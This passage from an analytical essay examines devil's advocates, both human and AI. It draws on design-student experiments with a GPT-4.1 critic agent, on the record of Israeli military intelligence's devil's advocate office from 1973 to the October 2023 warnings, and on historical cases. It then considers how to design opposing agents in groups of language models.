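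Seniors also complained that the agent changed its position as the group's opinion moved, which made it less credible. This is hard to avoid with a standing critic, because an agent whose task is to oppose the prevailing view has to switch sides whenever the group does, while an authentic dissenter can keep defending the same position. Giving the agent an assigned stance, such as "argue for the second contractor throughout", would make it more consistent, but it would stop being a critic if the group came to favor the second contractor.

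### An AI opponent for a single designer

*Enacting Constructive Conflicts* tested an AI opponent with people working alone, so no participant had a majority to side with. Forty-five design students each drafted a proposal for redesigning a city website for reporting potholes, graffiti and similar problems. They spent about 15 minutes reviewing their proposals and then revised them.

The three groups of 15 differed only in the review. One group reflected without help. Another followed written steps for thinking about conflicts between the people affected by a design. In the third, an agent based on GPT-4.1 read the proposal and raised four objections on behalf of people such as city staff or older residents. The student marked the useful ones, and the agent then raised four more. The researchers made the agent's tone adversarial, and the students knew that an AI had written the objections.

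The written steps came from the agent's own system prompt. This makes them an unusually good control, because comparing them with the agent shows how much the agent adds to the advice it follows.

| Average per student | Reflected alone | Written steps | AI opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas edited | 0.53 | 1.60 | 1.93 |
| New ideas added | 2.13 | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Reconsidered what makes the design effective (1–7) | 4.00 | 5.47 | 5.47 |
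| Activity changed their design thinking (1–7) | 3.60 | 4.13 | 5.33 |

Students who faced the agent and students given the written steps both edited significantly more than those who reflected alone. The agent group edited more than the written-steps group, but the difference was not significant, and the two groups reported exactly the same amount of reconsideration. The agent's clearest advantage is in the last row, where only the students who faced it scored significantly higher than those who reflected alone.

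As a side effect, students who followed the written steps also added significantly fewer new ideas than students who reflected alone. One said that imagining the objections of the people affected "brought all those ideas down". Students with the agent added more new ideas than the written-steps group and fewer than those who reflected alone, but both differences could be due to chance. They deleted four ideas in total, compared with three in the written-steps group. The study's summary therefore overstates the results when it says that students with the agent generated and discarded more ideas than those with written steps.

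Some individual changes were good. One student had planned for software to merge duplicate reports automatically. The agent objected that residents might feel their effort had been wasted, so the student changed the plan to keep each resident's name on the shared report. But the study measured the number of edits and students' opinions, without outside judges to rate the final designs, and a student can make many edits without improving a design. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts* warns that students might treat each objection as an item on a to-do list, or believe that an idea is sound because it survived an argument with an AI.

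The students seem to have taken the agent more seriously than the seniors in the Korean experiment did. They attached 125 labels to its objections, of which half were "useful" and about a quarter were "not useful". One student said it was hard not to think about the points because they had some validity. This may be partly because the students had time set aside to read the objections and had to respond to each one, while the seniors could ignore them in a busy chat. Lee and colleagues now suggest making every member reply briefly to the agent before the group votes.

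Before the second round, the students could also list decisions that they did not want the agent to challenge, and 11 of the 15 listed existing ideas. Several protected their plan to use a chatbot or some other form of AI. Designers may have good reasons to settle a question and move on, but they could also end up protecting the ideas that most need to be challenged.

Nemeth recommends a practice that fits the finding that written steps did nearly as well as an agent. After staff at the investment firm Finchwood Capital decide to make an investment, the firm requires a memo arguing against it. The memo's writer spends several days on it and has to defend it under questioning. Nemeth calls this about as close to authentic dissent as a group can get without a dissenter, but she offers no figures on whether it improves the firm's choices. Her own experiments measured how the devil's advocate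 role affected the audience. The memo is still an assigned stance, but it may work differently because its writer has to think through the opposing case.

### What to tell agents about the opponent

People in these experiments knew that the critic was playing a role or that it was an AI. In a group made only of models, the designer decides what the agents know about each other, and can label a speaker as the devil's advocate or present the same text as coming from an ordinary peer. Most of the model experiments described so far varied the opponent's instructions but not what its listeners knew about those instructions.

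Models may not react as Nemeth's participants did, because some of her explanations apply poorly to them. A model has no job or friendships to risk by disagreeing, so its dissent can't show courage. But models learn from human writing, in which people often dismiss a devil's advocate, and they may have learned to do the same.

If models do discount a labelled advocate, a designer might hide the label, but that would make agents more doubtful of every plan, including the good ones. The advocate always objects, and an agent that thinks an objection is sincere will treat the mere fact that someone objected as evidence against the plan.

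Testing this would be easier with models than with people because it needs no actors or partitions. A researcher could collect questions on which a model's first answer is known to be right or wrong and write one objection to each answer. Copies of the model would read the same objection presented as a peer's own opinion, as an assigned role, or as an assigned role that matches the peer's own opinion. Another group of copies would reconsider without reading any objection, as in the control that Hao and colleagues used.

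Suppose that under a given label, listeners abandon a share $w$ of their wrong answers and a share $s$ of their right ones. The objection is selective to the extent that $w$ exceeds $s$, so the effect of the role on selectivity is

$$(w_{\text{own opinion}} - s_{\text{own opinion}}) - (w_{\text{assigned}} - s_{\text{assigned}}).$$

This difference would be zero if the label makes listeners equally reluctant to give up right and wrong answers. A positive difference would mean the label makes the objection less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. The researcher could also repeat Nemeth's measures by asking each copy for its reasons on both sides, or for as many solutions as it can find.

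Designers of model groups can get sincere disagreement by questioning several models in advance and adding one whose prior belief differs from the group's, which managers can rarely do. Designers can also use what agents write in private. Under social pressure, the agents that Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues tested often made a different recommendation in private than in public. A system could pass the private recommendation to the other agents, much as Lee and colleagues' system relayed the junior's messages, and the agents would have no bonus to lose.

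The human experiments leave it unclear whether such a group should also have a devil's advocate. Nemeth's second experiment suggests that giving a sincere dissenter the official role takes away her advantage, while Greitemeyer and colleagues found that the role helped groups with real disagreement. The results may differ because, in a group that already disagrees, one member can play the advocate while another keeps dissenting sincerely. A test with models could compare a sincere dissenter alone, one who is also labeled the devil's advocate, and one alongside a separate agent in that role.

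## The case of Israeli military intelligence's devil's advocate office

Experiments with devil's advocates usually end within hours, so they can't show what happens when colleagues hear from the same critic for years. Israeli military intelligence has had a devil's advocate office for about five decades. In September 2023, the head of that office reportedly warned that Hamas, the armed group that ruled Gaza, would soon start a confrontation with Israel. Hamas attacked on 7 October. The rest of the record makes it hard to defend the claim that people ignored him because dissent was his job, although these events seem to fit it.

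### A critic inside military intelligence

On 6 October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel by surprise. Israeli military intelligence had seen their troops gather, but it believed that Egypt would not fight until it had aircraft and missiles able to strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. According to Israel Hayom's *The 'ears of the country' weren't listening*, decision makers were also certain they would get at least 48 hours' warning, enough to prepare on both fronts.

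Having a second group of analysts did not help, because the Americans made much the same mistake. Marchio (2023), in *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War of October 1973*, quotes their reports from that week. On 4 October they still thought a major war unlikely, and in a bulletin on the day of the attack they wrote that a military adventure would be "suicidal" for Syria's president.

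In November 1973, the Israeli government set up a commission of inquiry under Shimon Agranat, the head of the Supreme Court. The commission had to examine the intelligence available before the war, how the responsible units had analysed it, and whether the army had been ready (Israel Ministry of Defense, *Agranat Committee*). According to Roll (2025), in *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning?*, the commission saw military intelligence's dominance over assessments as a primary cause of the failure. It wanted military intelligence to have rivals: an intelligence adviser to the prime minister, a stronger research unit in the Foreign Ministry and a new analysis unit in the Mossad, the foreign intelligence agency. Most of these reforms did not last.

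Military intelligence also created a critic within its own ranks, the control department. Israelis often call it Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase from the Talmud that means roughly "the opposite is more likely". The critic therefore belonged to the very organisation whose dominance the commission had blamed. INSS's *Intelligence Supervision* (2024), a review by Kobi Michael of a Hebrew book about the department, notes the paradox that it draws its standing from a system it is supposed to unsettle. (INSS is an Israeli institute for security research.)

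Three of the office's former officers, Shmuel Even, Shlomo Kashi and Victor Israel, give the most detailed account of its work in *פרקליט השטן* ("The Devil's Advocate", 2023), the book that Michael reviewed. They describe a small department of fairly experienced researchers, led by a colonel, that issues many dozens of papers a year. Only a few of these are formal counter-assessments, which present evidence and arguments against the prevailing view, whether or not the head of the office believes them.

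Since 2008, the research division, which writes the official assessments, has had to answer the office's counter-assessments in writing, and the division's head or the chief of military intelligence has had to hold a discussion of them. The prime minister's staff also read some of the office's papers in 2000, and its 2023 warnings reportedly went to political leaders as well as commanders.

William Colby, the director of the CIA, wanted something similar in the United States after the 1973 war. According to Marchio, one of his deputies had a staff member play devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts. The deputy also suggested adding an "artificial" dissent, labelled as such, to estimates that passed unanimously year after year.

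Most of the officials Colby's staff consulted in 1974 disliked the idea. Some expected a role-player to drift towards extreme positions, partly because everyone would know it was a role. Another asked what policymakers could do with an objection nobody endorsed, other than worry about it. The staff also noticed managers were generally most willing to accept the versions least likely to have any real effect. The agencies never adopted the plan, but an organisation that chose its critic according to what managers would accept would have had only ritual opposition from the start.

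### The office's record before 2023

Even and colleagues tell four stories about the office and warn that each gives only one side. They think a few correct warnings are enough to justify the office's small cost. They argue against judging it by its accuracy, because if it were regularly more accurate than the research division, Israel should replace the division with it.

That standard is too generous, because false alarms use up readers' attention and make the next warning easier to dismiss. Four stories chosen from decades of papers can't show how many false alarms there were.

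The office's best-known success concerned southern Lebanon, where Israeli troops held a strip of land and fought Hezbollah, a Shiite armed movement with Iranian and Syrian support. Military intelligence expected a withdrawal without Syria's consent to bring more attacks, this time on Israel itself. In March 1998, Even, then head of the office, wrote a counter-assessment predicting that attacks on Israel would fall considerably, at least for the next few years. He reasoned that Hezbollah and Syria had long wanted Israel out and would not risk bringing its troops back. The leaders of military intelligence discussed his papers several times and rejected them.

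Israel left Lebanon in May 2000, and attacks along the border declined. Hezbollah abducted soldiers that October, and another abduction set off a war in 2006, but the forecast was roughly right. The reasoning deserves less credit, because the office gave two contradictory accounts of what Hezbollah wanted. According to Even, Hezbollah wanted Israel to leave. Kashi, who took over in November 1999, thought Hezbollah wanted Israel to stay, because it would lose its purpose as Lebanon's defender once the troops had gone. Attacks would fall after a withdrawal under either theory, so the decline doesn't show which was right.

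Kashi's role was assigned, but his dissent was authentic. He had argued for his view in papers in 1997 and 1999, before he joined the office. His sincerity did not make him persuasive inside military intelligence, where opponents pointed out that he had hypotheses but no supporting reports. The office's papers on the subject in May 2000 drew no recorded response. Aides to the prime minister, Ehud Barak, found the office's papers useful, but Barak had already resolved to leave Lebanon by July 2000, with or without an agreement, so the papers mainly gave him arguments for that decision.

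The second story began in 2003, when Kashi was teaching a class of naval intelligence officers. They asked whether Hezbollah had weapons designed to attack Israeli ships, and the standard answer was that nobody had reported any. Kashi reasoned that Iran made shore-to-ship missiles and gave Hezbollah whatever it requested, and that Hezbollah was unlikely to refuse them. He then searched the intelligence databases and found several reports of such missiles, some of which pointed to the C-802.

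He wrote to naval intelligence the next day and received no answer. Naval intelligence had drafted but never sent a reply saying that it knew of the reports and that Iran would have no reason to give a sophisticated missile to a terrorist organisation. Kashi checked the question every month, found nothing new and did not write again. On 14 July 2006, a C-802 hit the Israeli warship Hanit and killed four soldiers.

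Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Devil's advocacy and cyber security* lists this among the cases in which the devil's advocate made an impact. But it also says that the ship had not activated its anti-missile system, because naval intelligence denied that Hezbollah had such weapons. Even and colleagues, who have reason to claim credit, concede that the office did not change the navy's assessment or preparations. The office's only clear effect came after the attack, when Kashi learned by chance of a meeting to review the incident. Investigators there were blaming a lack of warning intelligence. He told them about his letter, and the army then redid that part of the investigation.

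In the third story, the office argued a case it only half believed. In August 2010, it wrote a counter-assessment on Egypt at the request of the chief of military intelligence. The research division expected power to pass smoothly from President Hosni Mubarak to someone in his circle. The office argued that the security establishment opposed an inherited presidency, and that suppressed public anger would probably break out around the time of Mubarak's death.

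The research division never circulated a written answer or held the required discussion, even though the office asked for a response. One section head did invite the critics to present their paper in January 2011, about a week before the revolution began. When his analysts asked the critics what they personally expected, the critics agreed that an orderly succession was the most likely outcome but said mass protest was a bigger risk than the analysts allowed.

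The critics' answer was arguably more useful than the paper because it separated the assigned argument from their own estimate and showed exactly where they disagreed with the analysts. A listener would have overestimated the critics' confidence in the paper after hearing it alone, and would have missed the warning after hearing only their forecast of a smooth succession.

The office also predicted in 2011 that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, would survive the uprising against him, while the research division thought he probably would not. He stayed in power until December 2024, though with Russian and Iranian help. The office was not necessarily right for the right reasons, as Even and colleagues admit.

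In the fourth story, the office was wrong and a specialist in the research division was right. In January 2006 the specialist, identified as Major Y., suggested that Syria was building a nuclear reactor in its eastern desert. He later admitted that he had misjudged Iraq's and Libya's nuclear programmes, and he worried that people would laugh at him. He therefore titled the paper "outside the box" and presented it as a kind of ipcha mistabra, so that he would look less irresponsible if he was wrong. In November 2006, the control department still judged Syria's nuclear work to be at an early stage. Israeli aircraft destroyed a nearly finished reactor in September 2007.

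Major Y. used the devil's advocate label to protect an opinion that he took seriously. Nemeth's experiments suggest that the label makes listeners think less, but the experiments did not measure how many objections people keep to themselves without it. In an organisation, the label might weaken each objection but lead more people to object.

According to INSS, the book finds that constant confrontation strains the critics' relations with the research division and makes it harder for them to keep working over time. It recommends combining confrontation with ordinary discussion. It also finds that the office is more effective when the chief of military intelligence trusts the office's head. This last finding is a judgment based on history, and the causation could run both ways, since a chief may trust a critic who has already proved useful.

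### The warnings of September 2023

By 2023 an earlier chief of military intelligence, Tamir Hayman, had decided to turn the office into a civilian body, though press reports still describe its head as an officer. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* relays a Channel 12 report that the office's head warned four times in the three weeks before the attack. According to the report, he sent written notes on 21 and 26 September, spoke at an annual strategic assessment session on the 26th, and repeated his argument at a weekly debate in front of the chief of military intelligence on the 27th, ten days before the attack.

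He argued against the assumption that Hamas wanted quiet in Gaza. His main claim was that Hamas "would soon launch a confrontation with Israel". He thought it would act because of progress towards normal relations between Israel and Saudi Arabia and signs of recovery in the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival in the West Bank.

As quoted, the warnings were based on Hamas's interests, much as the Lebanon papers had been based on Hezbollah's, and mentioned no signs of preparation. They gave no date and did not describe a mass raid across the border, so the confrontation they warned of could have been a round of rocket fire. A commander who fully believed them might have readied the missile defences without changing the defences on the border.

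All these details come from a letter the officer wrote on 3 December, after the disaster, when he had an obvious interest in showing that he had foreseen it. He names the meetings and gives dates, so an inquiry could check his account. He says the notes went to all military and political decision makers, but this doesn't establish who read them.

The most important gap is how the notes' recipients reacted. The Times of Israel reports no reply, and it is unclear whether the notes were formal counter-assessments that required one. The army's review, which Roll summarises, found that military intelligence kept believing that Israel had deterred Hamas and that the group's leader, Yahya Sinwar, wanted quiet, so the warnings did not change the assessment. Officers may have rebutted them, discounted them because of their source, or never read them, and each failure would need a different remedy.

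It would also be wrong to assume that every reader should have been convinced. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a minister put the chance of a Hamas attack in the coming month at 2%, and that such a warning is three times as likely before an attack as at other times. The chance then becomes

$$\frac{0.02 \times 3}{0.02 \times 3 + 0.98} \approx 5.8\%.$$

The minister could reasonably still think an attack was unlikely. But a precaution that would prevent the damage is now worthwhile if it costs less than about 6% of that damage, compared with 2% before. That could justify closer surveillance of Gaza for a few weeks, though perhaps not a long call-up of reserves. Some of the American officials who disliked devil's advocacy in 1974 also saw a use for it where the unlikely outcome would be very serious.

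### Dissenters who had no such role

Dissenters without the role fared no better, which suggests that the role did not cause the failure. The Times of Israel lists surveillance soldiers on the Gaza border among the sources that the army misread or ignored. In November 2023 the New York Times reported that an analyst in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, had warned in July of a Hamas exercise that resembled a captured plan for invading Israel. A colonel in the army's Gaza division dismissed her concern. According to Roll, the southern command's intelligence officer had complained in May that Unit 8200 was devoting too little effort to Gaza, but the gaps remained.

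The case therefore can't show whether assigning dissent made it fail or was harmless. If the leaders were too sure of themselves for any warning to move them, both assigned and unassigned dissent would have failed, whatever effect the role usually has. The dissenters also differed in rank, evidence and audience, so the comparison lacks the controls of Nemeth's experiments.

Roll writes that the assumption came to a considerable extent from Israel's political leadership, which had built its Palestinian strategy on it. As long as Hamas ruled Gaza and a separate Palestinian leadership governed in the West Bank, the government could argue that negotiating over a state had little point. The leaders therefore had their own reasons to keep the assumption, since accepting the warning would have meant questioning their policy as well as the forecast.

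The warnings might have been stronger if someone had combined them. The border soldiers and the analyst had seen signs of preparation, while the devil's advocate offered a motive and a reason to expect action soon. This information was spread across the organisation, as in the hidden profile experiments. It is not publicly known whether the devil's advocate had seen the other warnings. If he had not, access to them could have helped him more than being asked again to argue an opposing view.

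### Proposals for reform

Reformers have generally wanted independent rivals to military intelligence rather than a better critic inside it. In 1963, ten years before the Agranat Commission, another commission called for a stronger Foreign Ministry unit and an adviser to the prime minister. After Israel misjudged Iraq and Libya, a parliamentary inquiry in 2003–2004 proposed moving political and strategic intelligence to the Mossad. Roll attributes the lack of change mainly to organisational inertia, resistance from military intelligence and politicians' indifference.

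Zvi Zamir, who led the Mossad in 1973, gave a more political explanation. He believed that ministers in Yitzhak Rabin's government did not want the prime minister to have so much authority over intelligence, and that Rabin did not think the matter was worth fighting over. Amos Granit and Even, the former devil's advocate, later objected that moving the main responsibility to a civilian body would be expensive.

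A single agency was responsible for Egypt and Syria in 1973, but in 2023 military intelligence shared responsibility for Gaza with the Shin Bet, the domestic security service, and both missed the attack. More agencies would not necessarily have prevented the failure, because rivals with separate budgets can still share an assumption, especially one that their political leaders favour.

Little had changed by June 2025. The army and the Shin Bet had published parts of their internal reviews, but the government was reluctant to appoint an official commission of inquiry. Roll wanted a thorough examination of who should assess threats for the nation, but did not call for military intelligence to lose the job. Hanan Shai, a reserve colonel, argued instead that Israel should depend less on warning and be able to defeat an enemy even when warning fails. On that view, the office's main weakness would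 hardly matter, because security would no longer depend on anyone believing the office.

### The Church's advocate and the dissenter on Vietnam

The original devil's advocate worked under better conditions. According to Marchio, Pope Sixtus V created the post, formally called the Promoter of the Faith, in the late sixteenth century. Its holder had to document every possible argument against a candidate for beatification or sainthood. The post lasted close to 400 years, according to the introduction to the same Hebrew book, Maarachot's *פרקליט השטן*.

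The promoter objected in every case, so only his arguments, not the fact that he objected, could be informative. His arguments carried weight because the candidate's side had to answer them before the case could go forward. Both sides also had plenty of time, and the question stayed the same for years. An intelligence officer who demands an answer about next month's war has neither that much time nor a fixed question.

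Pope John Paul II greatly reduced the devil's advocate's role in 1983 and went on to canonise far more people than his recent predecessors. The increase is weak evidence that the advocate had been holding the numbers down, because the same reforms simplified the whole process and John Paul II wanted to recognise more saints from more countries.

In a 1968 Atlantic essay, *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, James Thomson described how a sincere dissenter on American policy in Vietnam acquired the role informally. Thomson was an East Asia specialist who had worked at the State Department and the White House. When George Ball, the under secretary of state, began to voice doubts about the war, his colleagues encouraged him to become their in-house devil's advocate and asked him to speak from time to time. Thomson called this the domestication of dissenters. Ball could feel that he had fought for what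 was right, and his colleagues could feel that they had heard the opposing case, while the escalation went on.

Like the advocate in Nemeth's second experiment, Ball was known to believe his own argument, and the role of devil's advocate may have reduced his influence, as it apparently reduced hers. But Thomson was a critic of the war interpreting events he had seen from the inside, and we can't know how the meetings would have gone if Ball hadn't been labeled a devil's advocate. Thomson acknowledged that matters might have got worse faster if Ball had kept silent.

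### How an AI agent's position differs

The table compares these dissenters with an agent instructed to oppose a group of language models. The last row describes common designs, and a designer can change any entry in it.

| Dissenter | Believes the objection | Objects | Who has to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoter of the Faith | Not necessarily | In every case | The candidate's side |
| Israeli office | Sometimes | Formally, a few times a year | The research division, since 2008 |
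| George Ball | Yes | When colleagues ask | Nobody |
| Assigned AI agent | Usually not | In every round | Usually nobody |

The Israeli office could apparently see much of what the analysts saw, and in the missile case this was enough. The reports were already in the databases, and Kashi found them by searching as if the accepted answer were wrong. An AI agent could search a group's documents in the same way, but a copy of the group's model is likely to misread the same passages, a handicap Kashi did not have. In the reactor case, Major Y. succeeded through years of specialist work and daily contact with the people collecting intelligence. Telling a general-purpose critic, human or artificial, to disagree does not provide that experience or contact.

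An officer who argues a case for long enough may come to believe it, look for evidence and raise it again a year later. Kashi kept the missile question open for three years. An agent's own arguments can influence what it writes later in the same conversation, but they don't carry over to the next debate unless the system stores a record. If an objection needs time to gather support, the designer has to preserve it, for instance in a file of unresolved objections that agents recheck when new documents arrive.

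It is easier to find out what an agent thinks without its role than what an officer thinks. The analysts in the Egyptian case had to ask the critics and trust their answers. A designer can measure the model's prior belief and give it to the judge along with the assigned argument. The judge could then see how far the two differ, as was possible with the critics on Egypt.

One of the better reasons for an organisation to have a devil's advocate is to protect people from the ridicule that Major Y. feared. That reason does not apply to an agent, which has no career to lose. Models may still imitate the caution of employees when a prompt describes favours and superiors, but a designer can usually leave those details out.

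The office rarely writes formal counter-assessments, so its decision to write one can signal that it doubts the prevailing view. A designer could try to make an agent's objections similarly informative by limiting them, say to five in every hundred tasks, but this would help only if the agent could tell where the group was more likely to be wrong. The Israeli signal is also imperfect, because the chief of military intelligence asked for the paper on Egypt, and the paper therefore reflected his interest in the subject as well as the office's doubts.

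Software can enforce a duty to answer more reliably than military intelligence enforced its 2008 rule, by blocking a final decision until the group has responded to each objection. But a language model can produce a plausible reply to anything. Naval intelligence's unsent draft would have shown Kashi that the navy's confidence rested on a belief about what Iran would give Hezbollah, which he could then have challenged with Iran's record of supplying rockets and armed drones. A useful rule might therefore require the group to name the assumption or evidence it relies on, and give the opponent one chance to respond to it.

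People also grow used to warnings, as Even and colleagues observe about the office's readers, but agents that start each task afresh do not. Designers can test an opposing agent on questions with known answers and count its false alarms, which nobody can do for the Israeli office.
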